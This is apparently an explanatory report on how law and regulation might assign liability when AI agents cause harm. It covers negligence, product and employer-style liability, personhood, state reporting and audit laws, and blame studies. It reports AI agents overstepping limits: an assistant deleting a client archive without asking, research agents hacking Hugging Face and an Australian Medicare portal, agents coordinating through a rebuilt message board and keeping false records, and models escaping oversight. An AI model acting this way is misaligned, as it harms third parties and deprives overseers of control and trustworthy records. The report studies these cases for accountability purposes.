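| Separate what people told the system to do from what it chose to do | In Carro and Lagnado's study, this distinction changed blame on both the AI and its user by 25 points or more | Tested, with an invented crime |
| Leave out human names, hobbies and gendered pronouns | A human biography raised blame on Joo's AI | Tested for the whole biography, not for pronouns alone |
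| Check for missing facts before replacing verbs | Average ratings of "Dr. AI" and its company hardly changed with the wording | Tested once, on 122 students |
| Name the company and the decisions it made | Carro and Lagnado's participants gave a careless developer more blame than the AI that chose the crime | Inferred, because no version left the carelessness out |
| Report persistence, coordination and false records as actions, without adding feelings | OpenAI fixed one flaw, and agents built a new message board the day after tests resumed | Inferred |
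| Say whether anyone has reproduced the behaviour | Claude Mythos 5 attacked again in the UK institute's replays | Inferred, because the replays tested a model and not readers |
| Present an agent's written reasoning as evidence of its motive, not proof | Outside investigators revised the companies' first explanation after reading the reasoning | Inferred |

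## What attributed agency means for law and regulation

How people describe an incident affects which remedy they favor. If they see the AI office assistant that deleted the client's archive as a faulty product, the natural response is product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective goods. If they blame careless companies, lawmakers can let victims sue for negligence and can require audits before anything goes wrong. If they see the assistant as an autonomous agent, they may want limits on what such agents can do, or a rule that makes a company responsible for its agents as an employer is for its staff.

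People who see AI systems as capable agents can end up asking for major government action. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that in July nearly 1,400 technology workers asked the US government to start planning a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI. One of them, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, later wrote that the attack had shown agents cooperating as a swarm and that they may coordinate better and faster than people.

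But these remedies can be combined. In the Hugging Face attack, liability could have covered the cost of the clean-up, an auditor might have asked about the message board seen in May, and a limit on how long agents may run unsupervised could have ended the attack sooner. The remedies can also conflict, because a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to publish less. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. Stronger liability therefore makes mandatory reporting more important.

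Calling a system goal-directed does not excuse its maker. The law already holds employers responsible for their employees, even though employees think and plan for themselves.

### One lost archive under four legal rules

Suppose the archive held building surveys, and the client has to spend $40,000 to repeat them. The client may have a contract with the architects to rely on. But if an AI agent breaks into a stranger's server, the stranger has no contract with anyone involved, so the rules below matter most to people in that position.

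To win a negligence claim under American law, as Nguyen and colleagues summarise it, the client generally has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss closely enough connected to it. A claim against the practice is easy to make because it kept no backup. A claim against the developer needs evidence of what its staff knew and which safeguards they could have added. The assistant's agency matters here only as a reason to take more care. A developer that advertises an assistant's ability to find its own way of doing things will struggle to argue that a bad choice was unforeseeable. If everyone took reasonable care, there is a responsibility gap, and the client bears the $40,000 loss.

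Under **strict product liability**, the client does not have to prove carelessness, only that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the loss. The client could argue that software able to delete files permanently without asking is badly designed. In the United States, it is uncertain whether an AI model counts as a product. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill for state legislatures that would classify AI models as products and treat the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. American courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in tort, so the client might have to persuade a judge that lost files are damaged property.

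The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A developer therefore can't escape liability just by saying that an AI assistant decided on its own to delete something.

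Even so, the client would recover nothing under the directive, which excludes data used for professional purposes. A family might have a claim if their AI assistant destroyed their photographs. Hugging Face could not claim compensation, because only human beings can do so and because most of the agents that attacked it ran on a research model that OpenAI had never put on the market.

Some proposals go further. *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (Weil, 2024) argues that creators of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would apply strict liability to catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. A court could then award damages without deciding whether a person or the AI had made the harmful choice.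 However, a developer might have to pay for harm it had no practical way to prevent. According to a Future of Life Institute summary, developers that make a model's weights publicly downloadable would be liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving versions modified by other people.

**Employer-style liability** fits the autonomous-agent reading best. An employer generally has to pay when an employee negligently harms someone while doing the job, even if the employer was careful. This can cover acts the employer had forbidden, if the employee did them as a way of doing the work. By analogy, OpenAI could not avoid liability by pointing out that its instructions prohibited attacking anything but the assigned target.

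The rule needs some adjustment to apply to software. It normally applies when an employee has committed a legal wrong, which an AI system can't do, so a court would have to ask whether a human assistant who deleted the folder without checking would have been negligent. The answer is probably yes. The court would also have to decide whether to treat the practice or the developer as the employer. The practice gave the AI assistant its work, but the developer trained it and is better able to change how it behaves. The court wouldn't have to make this choice when one company both builds and runs the agents, as OpenAI did.

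**Legal personhood** would let the client sue the assistant itself. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to compensate for the damage they caused. A claimant would not need to trace the harm to a particular company, which could help if an agent kept running after its operator had disappeared.

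The main objection to making the assistant a legal person is that it has no money. Somebody would have to give it assets or insurance, and lawmakers could instead require that person or company to insure against the harm. If a developer could set up each assistant as a separate legal person with $1,000, a client who won the case would still lose $39,000. Personhood is the only one of the four options that could make it easier to excuse the maker. A judgment against the assistant would also deter nobody unless it affected how people build the next one. And personhood usually brings rights as well as duties, so a system that could be sued might also be able to own property or challenge its own deletion.

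### Dividing fault between developers and deployers

Colorado's 2026 law replacing its earlier AI Act divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. The rule covers claims under the state's antidiscrimination law about important decisions that an automated system materially influenced.

For example, suppose a lender's scoring software unlawfully rejects an applicant, who sues and wins $50,000. The jury puts 70% of the fault on the developer, which ignored test results that showed signs of bias, and 30% on the lender, which ignored complaints. If each owes only its own share, the developer pays $35,000 and the lender $15,000. The software has no share, however independent it seemed. The rule would not help with the lost archive or a hacked server, since neither involves discrimination.

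Elsewhere, companies can divide the cost by contract. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as largely a private matter between corporations that can protect their own interests. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use such contracts to shift liability to businesses with little ability to test the model. Its strict liability bill would void any contract that forces others to cover a developer's losses.

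Nguyen and colleagues suggest a different exception, for companies or people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Each would be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect everything owed from any one of them. For example, mock juror P033 left the victim with $30,000 of a $100,000 loss, because the user had no money. Under this exception, the victim could collect $75,000 from the deployer, everything except the victim's own 25% share. That would undo the effect of blame leakage to the user, but not of leakage to the victim. It could also make a deployer with 1% of the fault pay almost everything.

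### The agency that lawmakers assume

American politicians often describe AI systems as culprits and then propose to hold companies responsible. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that AI developers are free to regulate themselves even though their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), describes models "escaping human oversight and even committing cybersecurity crimes". Its signatories write that the companies can't be trusted to set the safety rules.

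The same combination appears in bills on liability. Targeted News Service carries Representative Lori Trahan's announcement of her draft CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct). "Misconduct" sounds like something only an agent can commit, yet *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. These politicians apparently see no conflict between describing an AI as acting and holding a company liable for what it does. Their press releases don't show how jurors or voters would respond to the same words.

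The SAFE AI Act draft combines remedies from every reading. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, it would:

- make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties
- place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use, including internal use
- let the commerce secretary block the release of models that seem unacceptably dangerous
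- let a federal AI centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and require meaningful human oversight.

"Unintended" here means unintended by the developer. The draft therefore covers cases where a model does something its developer never wanted, and treats this as a reason for the developer to pay. That is close to employer-style liability, with the developer as the employer. Giving evaluators access before internal use also matters, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider very long given the pace of AI.

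The Trump administration has preferred to rely on existing liability law. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think this would work better than new rules. But legal experts told Eastland that there are few precedents on who must pay for damage caused by rogue agents, or on how careful developers have to be. Whether users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do is also unsettled. Until courts decide such cases, a company can't easily work out what carelessness would cost it.

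The administration has relied on more than lawsuits. In October its AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately, and Hashim and colleagues report that it later gave the leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Senators have discussed a stronger version of the negligence approach that would let the government act on carelessness before anyone is hurt. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

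### Reporting, audits and investigations

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder or theft if a human did it. Lawmakers could therefore compare an AI system's actions to human crimes and put the duties on its developer without deciding whether the system has a mind.

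The law's thresholds are high. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls also counts, but only in some circumstances. A law could require reports of much smaller incidents, which would show a pattern before it led to a catastrophe.

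When New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, it will shorten the deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois adds a check on companies' self-reporting. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the state's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

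An incident in Australia shows why reporting deadlines matter. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A government has reason to object to a three-month delay whether it thinks the agent schemed or malfunctioned. But deadlines usually start only when a company learns of an incident, so they help little if nobody is monitoring the agents.

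METR, the evaluation group whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wants independent investigations of incidents as well as prompt reports. It published its proposal on July 28, a month before the findings on the Hugging Face attack came out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions METR wants outsiders to answer: what "motives" drove the behaviour, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and which parts of their training had encouraged the behaviour. Investigators would need to run the models, interview staff and search the training data. They could also remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changed.

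METR's proposal is a good answer to the worry that talking about an agent's motives distracts from the company, because METR wants investigators to trace those motives to the company's choices. The August investigation did only part of this because its agreed scope excluded training. Since the proposal is voluntary, a company can refuse access, which also lets it decide which questions outsiders can ask.

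| Measure | Main remedy | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks and incident reports | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Enacted, audits start in 2028 |
| Colorado's replacement AI law | Fault divided between developers and deployers | Enacted in 2026 |
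| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective software | Adopted, covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Liability, government testing and limits on capability | Discussion draft |
| CLAIM Act | Easier lawsuits against developers | Discussion draft |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Introduced in the Senate |
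| Future of Life Institute bills | Product liability, and strict liability for catastrophes | Model bills for states |
| METR's investigations | Independent study of causes | Voluntary proposal |

### Humanlike words in statutes

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that lawmakers should avoid humanlike language even when they mean to regulate companies. The phrase "AI makes a decision" in a statute blurs the difference between software producing an output and an institution choosing to act on it. Brookings would keep "decide" for people and institutions, and use verbs such as "classify", "rank" and "detect" for systems. It also recommends that laws name who does what. For example, a rule could replace "AI verifies identity" with a statement that a contractor uses a face-matching program from a named developer, with set match thresholds.

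This works well for software that ranks job applicants, because someone at the company decides whether to follow the ranking. It works less well for an agent like the assistant, which deleted the archive without a person first deciding whether it should. A law that covered only human decisions to use an AI's output might not apply to the deletion, or might leave lawyers arguing that the office manager had "decided" on it by asking for more disk space.

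Brookings also states that AI systems do not choose their objectives. A bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee more cautiously defines AI systems as software that works towards "human- or machine-defined objectives". That wording makes it harder for a company to argue that the law doesn't apply because the machine set the goal. Brookings' best advice is to name the company that has each duty, which doesn't require denying that the system can choose anything. Brookings doesn't test whether humanlike wording has led a court or regulator to excuse a company, so the harm it warns of is plausible but not demonstrated.

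### Public blame as a sign of failed oversight

People who blame an AI system may be telling investigators something useful even if the system can't be responsible. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept that blaming AI can shield the people behind it, but think that institutions should study such blame instead of dismissing it as scapegoating. They distinguish three kinds of complaint, which the office's staff might express like this:

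| Complaint | What it may reveal | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no idea why it picked that folder." | People don't understand the system | Explanations and records of its actions |
| "It never gave me a chance to stop it." | People have lost control | Approval steps and the power to intervene |
| "It should never be able to destroy a client's records." | The system crossed a moral or safety boundary | Whether anyone should use it for this work at all |

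Killoran and Park apply the idea to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer. Patients' families allege that the company used an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care, counting on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies this and says that human reviewers made the decisions. Families who complain that "the algorithm" overruled their doctors may be wrong to hold an algorithm responsible, but a court can investigate the issue they have raised by asking whether the reviewers could overrule the algorithm and whether they did.

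The mock-jury experiment offers some support. One participant mainly blamed the AI for deleting data without checking with anyone, and a company can fix a missing approval step. But blame can also rise when oversight hasn't changed. Joo increased blame on an AI by describing it as having a dog and liking hiking. Killoran and Park's article is an opinion piece, and they leave the link between kinds of complaint and legal outcomes to later research. For now, complaints are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for deciding who is liable.

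### Whether perceived agency changes support for rules

If seeing agency in AI changed which remedies people wanted, how officials described an incident could influence the law. The experiments with the office assistant Corion come closest to testing this. Pauketat and colleagues found that describing Corion as autonomous made people feel slightly more threatened but did not change their support for banning some kinds of advanced AI.

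That result leaves the more important link untested. Corion had harmed nobody, and the researchers did not ask participants about liability, audits or limits on capability. The British poll in which 64% supported holding companies liable did not measure how much agency people saw in the AI.

Researchers could test the link by giving randomly assigned groups different accounts of the same real incident, one emphasising the AI agents' plans and another the company's decisions. Participants would rate each remedy separately, because asking for a single favourite would not show who supports several. Most blame experiments suggest that the first account would raise support for limits on capability without lowering support for making the company pay, but that guess is too uncertain to justify a law.
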